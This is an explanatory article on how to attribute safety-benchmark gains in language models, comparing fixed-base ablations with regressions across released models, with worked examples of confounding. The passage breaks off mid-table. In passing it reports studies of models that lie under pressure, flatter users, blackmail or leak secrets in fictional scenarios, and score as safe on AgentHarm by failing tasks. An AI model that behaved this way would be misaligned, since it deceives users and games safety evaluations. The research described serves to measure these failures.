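# Attributing safety gains in language models: experiments on a fixed base model versus regression across released models

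## What does it mean to say that a safety method caused a gain?

Developers of large language models test them for safety before release, for instance by counting how often a model helps with a request it should refuse, and many publish the scores. When a new model scores better than the last one, the developer often credits a safety method added to its training. This is a causal claim, and a better score alone doesn't establish it, because a new model usually differs from the old one in many ways, any of which could have changed the score.

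Researchers have two main ways to check whether a safety method caused a gain. They can train copies of one model with and without the method and compare the copies, or they can gather safety scores for many released models and look for a statistical relation between the scores and use of the method. The two approaches estimate different things, which is easy to forget because both give results in percentage points.

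### How developers build a language model

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review. The result is a base model. It has a great deal of general knowledge, but it mostly just continues whatever text a user gives it and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Each complete execution of pretraining, called a pretraining run, starts from random internal settings and takes its data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different base models. For this reason, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and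 colleagues, 2026) defines a base model as the final state of a single run.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to typical questions. Preference training trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and an automatic signal rewards the good ones. The post-training recipe is everything the developer chooses at this stage, including the data, the order of the steps and the numerical settings.

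One base model can be trained into several quite different assistants. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI in which a single base is trained further in three ways. One variant writes out its reasoning before it answers, another gives short, direct replies, and the third is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. For the reasoning variant with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the stages up to the finished base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9, even though the team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. Most of what follows about experiments depends on post-training being much cheaper to repeat than pretraining.

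A safety intervention is the specific change whose effect is in question. It is often one part of the recipe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) introduced one example, OpenAI's safe-completion training. OpenAI had previously trained its models to comply or refuse based on the user's request. The newer method mainly changes the reward in reinforcement learning so that it depends on the answer. One grader scores the answer's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness on the same scale, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A seriously unsafe answer therefore gets zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because its helpfulness score is low.

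### How developers score safety

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts and a rule for grading the answers. The harmful-response rate is the share of answers that the grader marks as harmful. To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, had each model answer every prompt four times, and used another model to label each answer safe or unsafe. The roughly 36,000 labels for each model are then reduced to a few percentages.

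Developers publish the same kind of number under different names, often inverted so that higher is better. Anthropic reported an overall "harmless response rate" of 98.76% (±0.29 points) for Claude Opus 4.1, which is equivalent to a harmful-response rate of 1.24%. The industry consortium MLCommons, in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, grades systems from Poor to Excellent by comparing their percentage of violating responses with that of a reference system.

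These rates mean little without knowing which prompts were used. OpenAI built one of its benchmarks from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. A model that responds harmfully to 15% of the prompts in such a test could do so far less often in daily use.

### The running example

Suppose a developer releases an assistant and, eight months later, its successor. On the same benchmark, with the same grader, the old release gives harmful answers 15% of the time and the new one 10%. In the release notes, the developer attributes the drop to a new safety training method. Between the two releases, the developer also pretrained a new base model on newer and more heavily filtered data, replaced half of its fine-tuning examples and ran reinforcement learning for longer.

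The example is invented, but real announcements are similar. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and linked the rise to new training techniques. (A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should withhold.) According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes changes meant to improve behaviour, ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The new techniques may well account for most of the 32.5-point gain, but testing this would require training a second Astra without them and measuring its refusal rate.

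### What a causal effect is

The idea of that second, untrained-for Astra is the core of the standard definition of a causal effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out the version associated with the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a unit, meaning the thing that receives a treatment. Here the unit is a base model, b. It has two potential outcomes:

- Y_b(1) is the harmful-response rate it would have after post-training that includes the method.
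- Y_b(0) is the rate it would have after the same post-training without the method.

The causal effect of the method on b is the difference Y_b(1) − Y_b(0). Since Y counts harmful answers, a negative effect is an improvement.

Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so we need to specify what the developer would have done without the method. The developer could have used its old safety data or no safety data at all, and the method's effect would be different in each case. The controlled experiment by Yuan and colleagues compares safe-completion training with an equal amount of refusal training. It does not measure how much either one improves on a model with no safety training, though the improvement is presumably large.

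The harder difficulty is that nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A child spends fourth grade in either the new arithmetic programme or the standard one, so only one of the two test scores ever exists. Likewise, a released model was trained either with the safety method or without it. In the example, we observe Y_new(1), which is 10%, for the new release and Y_old(0), which is 15%, for the old one. The causal claim also requires Y_new(0), the rate for the new base model and the new recipe with only the safety method removed, and we observe it for neither release. The release notes implicitly use the old model's 15% in its place.

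A line of algebra shows what the substitution does:

Y_new(1) − Y_old(0) = [Y_new(1) − Y_new(0)] + [Y_new(0) − Y_old(0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the method on the new release. The second is the effect of everything else that changed in eight months. The benchmark reveals only their sum, and very different stories fit the same sum:

| Rate of the new release without the method | Effect of the method (points) | Effect of everything else (points) | Observed change (points) |
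|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 13% | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| 15% | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| 18% | −8 | +3 | −5 |

In the top row, the method did nothing, and the filtered data or the longer training produced the whole gain. In the bottom row, the method did more than the developer claimed. The new base model might, for example, know more chemistry and so give more usable answers to dangerous questions, and the method had to offset that before any gain could appear. A bigger benchmark would measure the 15% and the 10% more precisely, but it would not help to choose between the rows because it would not measure the missing rate.

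A method may raise a safety score by making the model more capable in general. The definition above counts such a gain as part of the method's effect. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability across released chat models.

### Three quantities behind one sentence

An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* recommends that researchers state it precisely before they choose a statistical model. The claim "The method reduced harmful answers by 5 points" could refer to at least three estimands, each relevant to different people.

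A developer deciding whether to keep the method in its next release wants to know its effect, Y_b(1) − Y_b(0), for a specified base model b and a specified recipe for the rest of training. The rest of the recipe matters because interventions can overlap. Ten thousand new safety examples may improve safety a lot if the recipe had none, but very little if it already had a million.

A standards body considering whether to recommend the method to the whole industry wants the average effect over a population of base models, which is the mean of Y_b(1) − Y_b(0). Holland's comparable case is a state education director choosing one reading programme for every first grader. The average may not match the effect on any individual model. If the method changes the rate by −9, −2, −1 and 0 points on four base models, the average effect is −3, but a developer who expects a 3-point reduction will be wrong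 whichever of the four they use. Anyone who quotes an average also has to name the population it covers, such as the open models of 2026 or the base models that companies will train next year.

A customer deciding whether to upgrade cares about the total change between two products, Y_new(1) − Y_old(0), regardless of which part of the training caused it. That total can include the effects of changes outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system, the finished product in which a developer may add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. If a tester reaches both releases through the public app, a better filter also contributes to the 5 points.

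The 5-point drop in the example is enough to answer the customer's question, but not the developer's or the standards body's. The developer would need to know Y_new(0), and the standards body would need both outcomes, or some substitute for them, across many base models.

### The two designs

A fixed-base ablation obtains the missing outcome by training another copy of the same base model. Researchers put each copy through a version of post-training, called an arm. The treated arm includes the safety intervention, and the control arm omits it or uses the older method instead. The base model, the rest of the recipe and the amount of training (the condition of matched compute) stay the same, so only the intervention varies, apart from chance differences such as the order of the training examples. Holland uses the term unit homogeneity for the assumption that two units are so alike that one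 can stand in for the other. Laboratory scientists prepare their samples carefully to make this assumption believable, whereas two copies of a base model are exactly identical. The controlled pair of Yuan and colleagues uses this design. Both models share an architecture, a pretraining corpus and the rest of the post-training recipe, and the only intended difference is the safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, meaning requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the rest. This is evidence about the effect on one base model under one recipe, and a different base model could respond differently.

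A cross-model regression uses models that already exist. Researchers collect safety scores for many separately developed models, note which ones received the intervention, add other recorded features such as a capability score, and fit an equation that relates the scores to all of these. The base models, data, recipes and developers all vary, and the equation can adjust only for differences that someone has recorded. Because the sample covers many base models, it has at least some bearing on the average effect. But methods are not randomly assigned to companies. Holland calls the unadjusted gap between treated and untreated units the "prima facie causal effect", and shows that if the method has the same effect on every unit, this gap equals the true effect plus the difference that would have existed between the two groups anyway. That extra term is the second bracket of the running example,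 now applied to a whole collection of models. It arises from confounders, factors that influence both whether a model received the intervention and how safe it scores. For example, a company with a large safety team is more likely to adopt a new safety method and also more likely to have filtered its pretraining data. If the regression has no record of the filtering, its estimate of the method's effect will include the benefits of filtering.

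## What does a regression across released models measure?

Stronger models may score better or worse on a safety test regardless of the safety methods used on them, so researchers who compare released models need a number for each model's general capability. The best-known way of producing one comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), which compared dozens of models. The study tests benchmarks and doesn't take the further step of crediting safety gains to particular methods.

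### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues started with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems). They analysed 26 post-trained chat models and, separately, 27 base models. They rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that no test would dominate just because its scores were more spread out.

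Next they reduced the columns to a single number by principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, and the list of weights is called the first principal component, PC₁. If B is the rescaled table, then

Capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)_i

A single capability score can summarize a model's results on several tests because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models'. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, for instance, scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

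Finally, they ran the same models on a safety benchmark, flipped its scale where necessary so that higher meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between the safety and capability scores. This correlation depends only on how each score ranks the models. It is 100% if the two rankings are the same, −100% if they are exactly reversed, and near zero if they are unrelated. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the team treated anything below 40% as low.

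Among chat models from 2024, around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms, had a correlation of 82.2% with capability. For resistance to jailbreaks written by humans, the correlation was −31.4%. For avoiding sycophancy, the habit of repeating whatever answer the user seems to prefer, it was −66.8%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

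Each of these percentages describes a benchmark on a particular set of models. The 82.2% means that ranking those chat models by ETHICS score gives almost the same order as ranking them by general ability. If a developer announces a better ETHICS score for a model that is also more capable, the extra capability could explain the whole improvement. But the calculation doesn't include which safety methods each model received, so it can't show whether any of those methods worked. In the running example, a high correlation would make the new release's capability a serious alternative explanation for the 5-point drop in harmful answers, but it wouldn't show how many of the 5 points were due to capability.

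### The Brier score

The study's clearest example concerns calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and a language model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it puts 70% on its answer. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two terms:

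Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))]

Here c is the model's confidence in an answer, p(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct, and E is the average over all answers. The first term is calibration error. The second term, called refinement, shrinks towards zero as the model becomes highly accurate.

In a hypothetical example, model A is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B is right 90% of the time but always reports 100% confidence, so it is overconfident, and its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. B has a much better (lower) score on a metric that people use for calibration, although only A is calibrated. If a developer then applies a calibration method to B so that it reports 90%, its score falls from 0.10 to 0.09. B's accuracy hasn't changed, so the whole improvement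 comes from calibration.

The real models behaved like A and B. Across chat models, the Brier score on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The correlation was 20.1% for the root mean square calibration error, which is the square root of the first term alone. So a metric that works well for comparing two versions of one model can mostly track accuracy when used to rank different models. Holding the model constant would avoid this problem, but Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would follow such a rule.

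Few safety scores can be divided into components so neatly, and capability can affect them in less visible ways. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so an agent can gain points by being incompetent.

### What later studies found

The 2024 correlations come from models that are now far behind. Later studies tested newer models, often measuring how a model behaves rather than what it knows. *Safetywashing* had already suggested that the two kinds of test might differ. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured whether models lie under pressure and found a correlation of −59.9% between training compute and honesty over 27 models, even though the larger models were more accurate. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents resort to dangerous capabilities,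 Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the worst behaved, while Claude 4 Sonnet was highly capable and behaved much better. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in everyday situations, also found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the harm score, where higher is safer.

*The MASK Benchmark* concludes that higher honesty scores probably come from design decisions and fine-tuning rather than from pretraining capability alone. That may well be right, but a negative correlation between honesty scores and compute is only consistent with this explanation. It doesn't establish it or show which design decision helped.

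These correlations may also be unstable. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and compared it with how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among their original 21 models the correlation was −0.45, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse. Among 19 models added later it was +0.07, and across all 40 it was −0.16. The uncertainty is wide enough that the shift could be chance, which is a reason not to rely on either figure.

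Correlations across released models are less reliable when the sample is small. With seven models, the same team saw an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless agent behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

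Wang and colleagues also found that the correlations between capability and safety within companies varied in sign and averaged near zero. Models from different companies with similar capability scores differed noticeably in safety. This fits the idea that something about how each company trains its models matters a lot, although they say that none of their results is causal.

### A reader's objection

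*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised *Safetywashing* on the discussion forum LessWrong soon after the paper came out. A commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations might reflect the history of AI development more than anything about the benchmarks. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on, so they may also have received more safety work. The commenter added that a correlation could reverse. More capable models score worse on benchmarks of dangerous knowledge, but that correlation could turn positive if future releases use methods that remove such knowledge. Someone could also lower a correlation on purpose by choosing which models to include.

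Co-author Adam Khoja, replying under the username adamk, agreed that nobody should read the correlations as causal. They depend on the choice of capability tests and models, and he and his co-authors did not claim that they would hold for stronger models or new safety techniques. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models scale up, which researchers and funders need to know when deciding where to put their effort. He also thought the method made most sense among models trained with a similar mix of techniques, or even within one model family.

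The base models partly test the objection because they have had no post-training, and so no safety work at that stage. Sycophancy had nearly the same correlation with capability in base models (−65.6%) as in chat models. For TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, the correlation was 69.7% in base models and 81.2% in chat models. Safety work in post-training can't be the main reason for these two results, but differences in pretraining data could be.

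Khoja's defence is reasonable, but the forecast is safe to rely on only if you expect the industry to carry on roughly as before. If shash42 is right about a given benchmark, its scores rise with capability partly because companies keep doing safety work as their models improve. A funder who concluded that scale would solve the problem, and stopped paying for that work, would remove one of the causes of the trend.

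### The regression that could credit a method

To credit a safety intervention, a researcher has to put it into the equation. The simplest version is

S_i = a + tT_i + bC_i + u_i

where i is one released model in the sample.

- S_i is the model's safety score. Let it be the percentage of answers that are not harmful, so the two releases in the running example score 85 and 90.
- T_i is 1 if the model received the intervention and 0 if it did not.
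- C_i is the capability score, which could come from the principal component method.
- a is the expected safety score of an untreated model whose capability score is 0.
- b is the number of safety points that go with one extra unit of capability, among models with the same T.
- t is the difference in safety between treated and untreated models of equal capability, and it is the number that a developer would like to quote.
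- u_i is everything else that moves the score, from data filtering to luck in the test.

Suppose treated models average 90 on safety and untreated ones 84, but the treated models are also 2 units more capable, and each unit of capability is associated with 2 more points of safety. Adjusting for capability reduces the 6-point gap to t = 6 − (2 × 2) = 2 points.

Capability usually leaves much of the variation between models unexplained. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compared 14 models on how well they worked out which task a user wanted and found that 39% of the variation between models was unrelated to capability. A regression of safety scores divides this kind of leftover variation between T and u, and t is the causal effect of the intervention only if several conditions hold.

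The hardest condition to meet is that no unmeasured factor influences both T and S once the regression includes capability. For example, if the regression has no variable for data filtering, t includes the benefit of filtering. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias.

The sample also needs overlap, meaning treated and untreated models at similar levels of capability. If every model with a capability score above 3 has had the method and no model below 3 has, the data contain no fair comparison. The regression still produces a value for t by extending the line for the untreated models past 3, where there is no data on them, so the value depends on the line staying straight. If the method works better on some models than on others, t is roughly an average that gives more weight to the capability levels where both groups are common.

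T must also mean the same thing for every model. "Safety reinforcement learning" might cover a few thousand prompts at one company and millions at another, with different graders and rules about what to refuse. Developers can't answer their questions with a single t for such a mixture, because none of them can apply the mixture.

Finally, treating one model must not change the score of another. This is doubtful for language models, because developers often train one model on the outputs of another (distillation). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. It also notes that leading developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. A model that a researcher codes as T = 0 may therefore have received part of the treatment through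 distillation. If that makes it safer, the gap between the groups shrinks and t understates the effect.

Screening the training data for safety content might not reveal this. *Imprinting* (2026) found that students can inherit a teacher's willingness to accept harmful requests from data that contain neither harmful requests nor refusals. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students picked up benchmark-related behaviour from number sequences written by a teacher, but inherited little of the teacher's tendency to refuse when a hidden trigger appeared. Because some traits transfer easily and others hardly at all, there is no standard correction to apply.

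### Coding the treatment from outside

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) shows how hard it is to fill in the T column without access to the training. It tested six models on 60 clinical scenarios in which caution could itself do harm. In one, a patient with ten days of a sedative left asks how to taper off it safely. Many scenarios had two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. The outcome of interest was how much more useful information a model left out when it answered the patient than when it answered the doctor. This gap is a possible side effect of safety training and doesn't measure safety as a whole.

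Gringras predicted that models with more intensive safety training would show a bigger gap. Before collecting the main data, Gringras used public information about the models' training to rank them by intensity, and registered the ranking. The plan excluded GPT-5.2 from this test because that model returned many empty answers, which left five models.

| Model | Registered rank for safety training (6 = most) | Gap between patient and doctor versions |
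|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | +0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | +0.37 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | +0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | +0.65 |

The rank correlation was 0.10 (p = 0.475), with an interval from −0.79 to 0.85. This interval is compatible with a strong relation in either direction. With five models, only a correlation above 0.90 would have been significant. The study therefore provides no real evidence for or against the prediction.

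The ranking is a bigger worry than the sample size. Swapping Llama and Mistral would raise the correlation from 0.10 to 0.70 without changing any measured gap, and public information gives little basis for deciding which of the two should rank higher. The notes beside the ranks include "European safety philosophy" for Mistral and give only the architecture type for DeepSeek. Gringras acknowledges that the training signals are not directly observable and that a direct test would have to manipulate the reward and measure the effect.

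Registering the ranking in advance was good practice because it stopped Gringras from adjusting the order to fit the results, but it couldn't ensure that the order was correct. Each model also came from a different company, so even a correlation of 1 would not have separated the effect of safety training from the effects of other differences between companies such as Anthropic and Meta. The outcome also depended heavily on which model graded the answers. The gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was +0.65 when Opus graded all the answers, including its own, and +0.06 when Gemini 3 Flash graded them.

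### The case for using released models

Despite these conditions, researchers use this design mainly because it takes little computing power and covers far more models than most experiments. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) makes the best case for it. A scaling law is a formula for how performance changes as developers use more computing power. Researchers normally fit one to a single family of models, which often comes in only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used 77 public base models from 21 families and trained no new models.

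Pooling families is awkward because some get more out of the same computing power than others. The team's solution was to assume that all models share a few underlying capabilities and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into them:

S_m ≈ θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f

In this formula, S_m is the capabilities of model m (not its safety score), C_m is the computing power used to train it, and θ_f and ν_f describe the efficiency of its family f. Three principal components captured about 97% of the variation in the benchmark results, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power.

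The formula, fitted to 47 weaker models, also accurately forecast the results of 30 stronger ones on several tasks. Ruan and colleagues registered predictions for models that did not exist yet, and these held up on releases as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Forecasting doesn't require t to be causal, so confounders matter much less as long as future models resemble past ones in the relevant respects.

Released models are also the products that people use. An experiment on a small open model may reveal little about a commercial assistant whose training methods are secret, but anyone with paid access can test that assistant directly. Outsiders can therefore use this design to check a company's claims even though they can't retrain its model. *Safety, or Just Capability?* has five authors, who all list themselves as independent researchers, and Gringras is a physician at a school of public health.

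Ruan and colleagues also estimated the effects of particular techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They fitted one curve to the models' scores without the technique and another to their scores with it, and the gap between the curves showed how the benefit grew with capability. This avoids the usual problem of the missing outcome because the researchers could change the prompt and test every model both with and without the technique. They could not do the same for a safety method that a company has already trained into a released model, because they cannot switch it off.

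## How do training data and post-training recipes bias the comparison?

A cross-model regression that leaves out a factor such as data filtering can attribute that factor's effect to the safety method. A short formula gives the size of the error.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose that only two things affect safety scores: the method (T) and the filtering of dangerous material out of the pretraining data (F). Each is 1 for a model that had it and 0 for a model that did not. Leaving capability aside for the moment, the score of model i is

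S_i = a + tT_i + dF_i + e_i

where t is the true effect of the method, d is the effect of filtering, and e_i is luck unrelated to either. A researcher with no record of F can only compare the average scores of treated and untreated models. Let p₁ be the share of treated models with filtered data and p₀ the share of untreated models with it. In a large sample the luck averages out, which leaves:

- average of the treated models: a + t + d·p₁
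- average of the untreated models: a + d·p₀
- gap between them: t + d(p₁ − p₀)

The estimate converges to the true effect plus a bias, which equals the effect of the omitted factor times the difference in how often that factor occurs in the two groups.

In a hypothetical sample of 40 models, the method raises safety scores by 5 points and filtering the training data raises them by 8. Three quarters of the models that use the method were trained on filtered data, compared with one quarter of those that don't.

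| | Filtered data | Unfiltered data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 treated models | 15 models scoring 93 | 5 models scoring 85 | 91 |
| 20 untreated models | 5 models scoring 88 | 15 models scoring 80 | 82 |

The method adds 5 points in each column, but the averages differ by 9 points, because 5 + 8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 9. If the shares are reversed, the averages become 87 and 86, and the regression estimates an effect of 1 point. That could happen if developers adopted the method mainly to make up for unfiltered data.

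A larger sample wouldn't remove this bias. With 4,000 models in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 9, and its narrow confidence interval would exclude the true value. Omitting filtering is harmless only if filtering has no effect on safety or is equally common among treated and untreated models. If the regression controls for capability, the bias depends on how the frequency of filtering differs between treated and untreated models of equal capability. If the regression omits several factors, their biases add up, though some may cancel.

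The formula is most useful for guessing the direction of the bias, because a researcher who doesn't know the values of d or the two shares may still have a good idea of their signs.

### Pretraining data

Base models differ in safety before any post-training. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi et al., 2024) tested about 40 models with 15,000 prompts in each of five languages and used another model to judge whether the answers were safe. The safest and least safe base models were almost 30 percentage points apart, and base models of similar size differed by up to 10 points.

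The study doesn't identify what caused these gaps, though filtering and the mix of sources are obvious candidates. It also found that instruction-tuned models are safer than base models, so post-training may narrow the gaps. If the treated models tended to start from safer bases, a regression will attribute whatever gap remains to the method.

Friedrich and colleagues sensibly advise people who fine-tune models on their own data to consider choosing a safer base, especially if they lack good safety data. But if a careful team follows this advice and also adopts a new safety method, the method will look better than it is in a regression across released models. If a developer instead adopts the method because its base model tested badly, the method will look worse than it is.

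### The rest of the recipe

Developers rarely change one part of post-training at a time. A new safety reward might arrive together with new fine-tuning data, and if every model with the reward also has the data, no regression can tell the two apart. Four invented models are enough to show why:

| Model | New safety reward | New fine-tuning data | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 91 |
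| B | yes | yes | 89 |
| C | no | no | 85 |
| D | no | no | 83 |

The top two average 90 and the bottom two average 84. Suppose the reward adds t points and the data adds r points. From the scores, we can infer only that t + r = 6. The reward could add all 6 points and the data none, or the reverse, or the reward could add 10 points while the data lowers the score by 4. All these answers fit the table equally well. Statistical software typically drops one of the two columns and attributes all 6 points to the other.

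Unlike in the filtering example, where the researcher lacked a record of F, the records here are complete. A thousand more models like these four would not help, because none of them would have one change without the other. Suppose a fifth model has the reward without the data and scores 86. The estimates become t = 2 for the reward and r = 4 for the data, but they depend heavily on that one model. If it had scored 88, they would be t = 4 and r = 2, and models with identical entries in this table already differ by 2 points.

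The combined figure of 6 points doesn't support a claim about the reward alone, but it is useful to a developer who would adopt the reward and the data together.

The bias is upward when the accompanying changes also aim at safety. It can be downward if the developer makes the model less likely to refuse in the same release, because a method that prevents harmful answers may then only offset that change.

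Even a complete record of which models had "safety tuning" would not show large differences in how they were tuned. Friedrich and colleagues describe Aya-23-8B as instruction-tuned and safety-tuned, but only 69% of its English answers were safe, compared with 97% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Investment in safety and release date

A company that invests heavily in safety, and so adopts new methods early, probably also tests its models more thoroughly and delays those that do badly. If it trains five candidates and releases the safest, the published model will tend to score well even if the new method did nothing. Training on tasks that resemble the test can have a similar effect. These practices bias the regression's estimate of the method's effect upward, and they are hard to control for because companies publish little about their internal work.

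Release date matters because methods spread over time, so models that use a given method tend to be newer. If other parts of training have also improved, the method's estimated effect includes those improvements. But safety does not always improve with time. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured sycophancy in eight Gemini models from three generations, using 350 prompts that invite flattery, agreement with false claims or approval of bad behaviour. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (least sycophantic) to 5 (most sycophantic). Without added safety instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in generation 3.0.

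A method with no effect would therefore look harmful if Google had introduced it in generation 2.5 (compared with 2.0) and helpful if Google had introduced it in 3.0 (compared with 2.5). Adding release date to the regression as a linear trend would not fix this, because the scores rose and then fell.

Comparisons over time can also mislead when the test changes. *PediatricAnxietyBench* (Zolfaghari, 2025) tested two Llama models on 300 questions about children's health, half written to imitate pressure from anxious parents, and found an average safety score of 5.50 out of 15. A follow-up with three models, *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026), reported averages between 9.70 and 10.39 and took the rise as a sign that safety training had improved across model releases.

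However, the follow-up used a different scoring rule. It tested the same two Llama models, on the same host and with the same instructions, plus one from Mistral. Under the first rule, an answer would earn 3 points if it sent the parent to a doctor, offered no diagnosis or dose, and contained none of the listed phrases for uncertainty or urgency. The same answer would earn 10 points under the new rule, and 10 was the median score for each of the three models in the follow-up. The new rule could account for the whole rise.

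### Training data from other models

Distillation blurs the line between treated and untreated models. It can also confound the comparison, because a student model may pick up the teacher's caution or lose some of its own. Which happens depends on the teacher and on which answers the developer selects.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports an audit of 21 open models, including two 32-billion-parameter models, one from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. DeepSeek made its model by fine-tuning the Qwen2.5-32B base model on answers from its larger model, R1, so the two share a pretraining run. On the OR-Bench benchmark, DeepSeek's model gave unsafe answers to 15.7% of the harmful prompts and Qwen's to none. Both refused fewer than 0.2% of the harmless prompts.

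A regression would treat these two models as unrelated if it recorded only the developer's name, and as the same if it recorded only the base model. Because they share a base model, comparing them gives fairly good evidence that post-training can make a large difference to safety. The comparison can't show which part of post-training was responsible, since the whole recipe differs.

### The serving platform

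Researchers run some models on their own machines and reach others through a company's website or API, where the company may add filters or a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message). If companies that use a new method also tend to filter their models, researchers will attribute the filters' effect to the method.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared 21 models in *S-EVAL* and found that Baidu's ErnieBot-4.0 had the highest safety scores in both Chinese and English. They suggested that this was because an outer safeguard checks content and filters sensitive words. If so, its English score of 87.6% isn't comparable with the 71.5% of Qwen-72B-Chat, whose weights anyone can download and run without such a filter. Extra safeguards don't guarantee a better rank, though. Friedrich and colleagues were surprised to find that Gemini 2.0, which Google offers only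 through an interface with additional safeguards, scored slightly below Gemma 2, a small open Google model.

Changing the system prompt can have a larger effect than changing the model. Keough repeated the Gemini tests with a short instruction to put truth above agreement and to challenge false premises. Average sycophancy across all eight models fell by 1.05 points, from 2.21 to 1.16, while the largest difference between generations was 0.74. A tester who compares two products without knowing their system prompts could easily credit better training for a difference caused by the prompts.

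Failures at the hosting service can also change a ranking. In Zolfaghari's follow-up, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 9.70, below the 10.36 of its 8-billion-parameter relative, and Zolfaghari called this a "scale paradox". But 24 of the 300 requests to the larger model failed because of the host's rate limits, and each failure counted as a safety score of 0. Without them, its average would be 9.70 × 300 / 276, or about 10.5, the highest of the three models. Zolfaghari reports that excluding the failures left the conclusions unchanged, which seems inconsistent with this arithmetic. All the failures occurred on the largest model, so in a regression they would look like an effect of size.

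### Do models from one family behave alike?

If these influences tend to go together within a company, its models should resemble one another, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that they do. Their audit used four benchmarks and more than 7 million answers to measure how often each model refused harmless prompts and complied with harmful ones. They report that both tendencies are stable within model families across generations and sizes, and infer that post-training objectives shape safety behaviour more than architecture does.

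The detailed results are less tidy. These are the shares of harmless prompts that some of the Llama and Qwen models refused on two of the benchmarks:

| Model | OR-Bench | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 8.6% |
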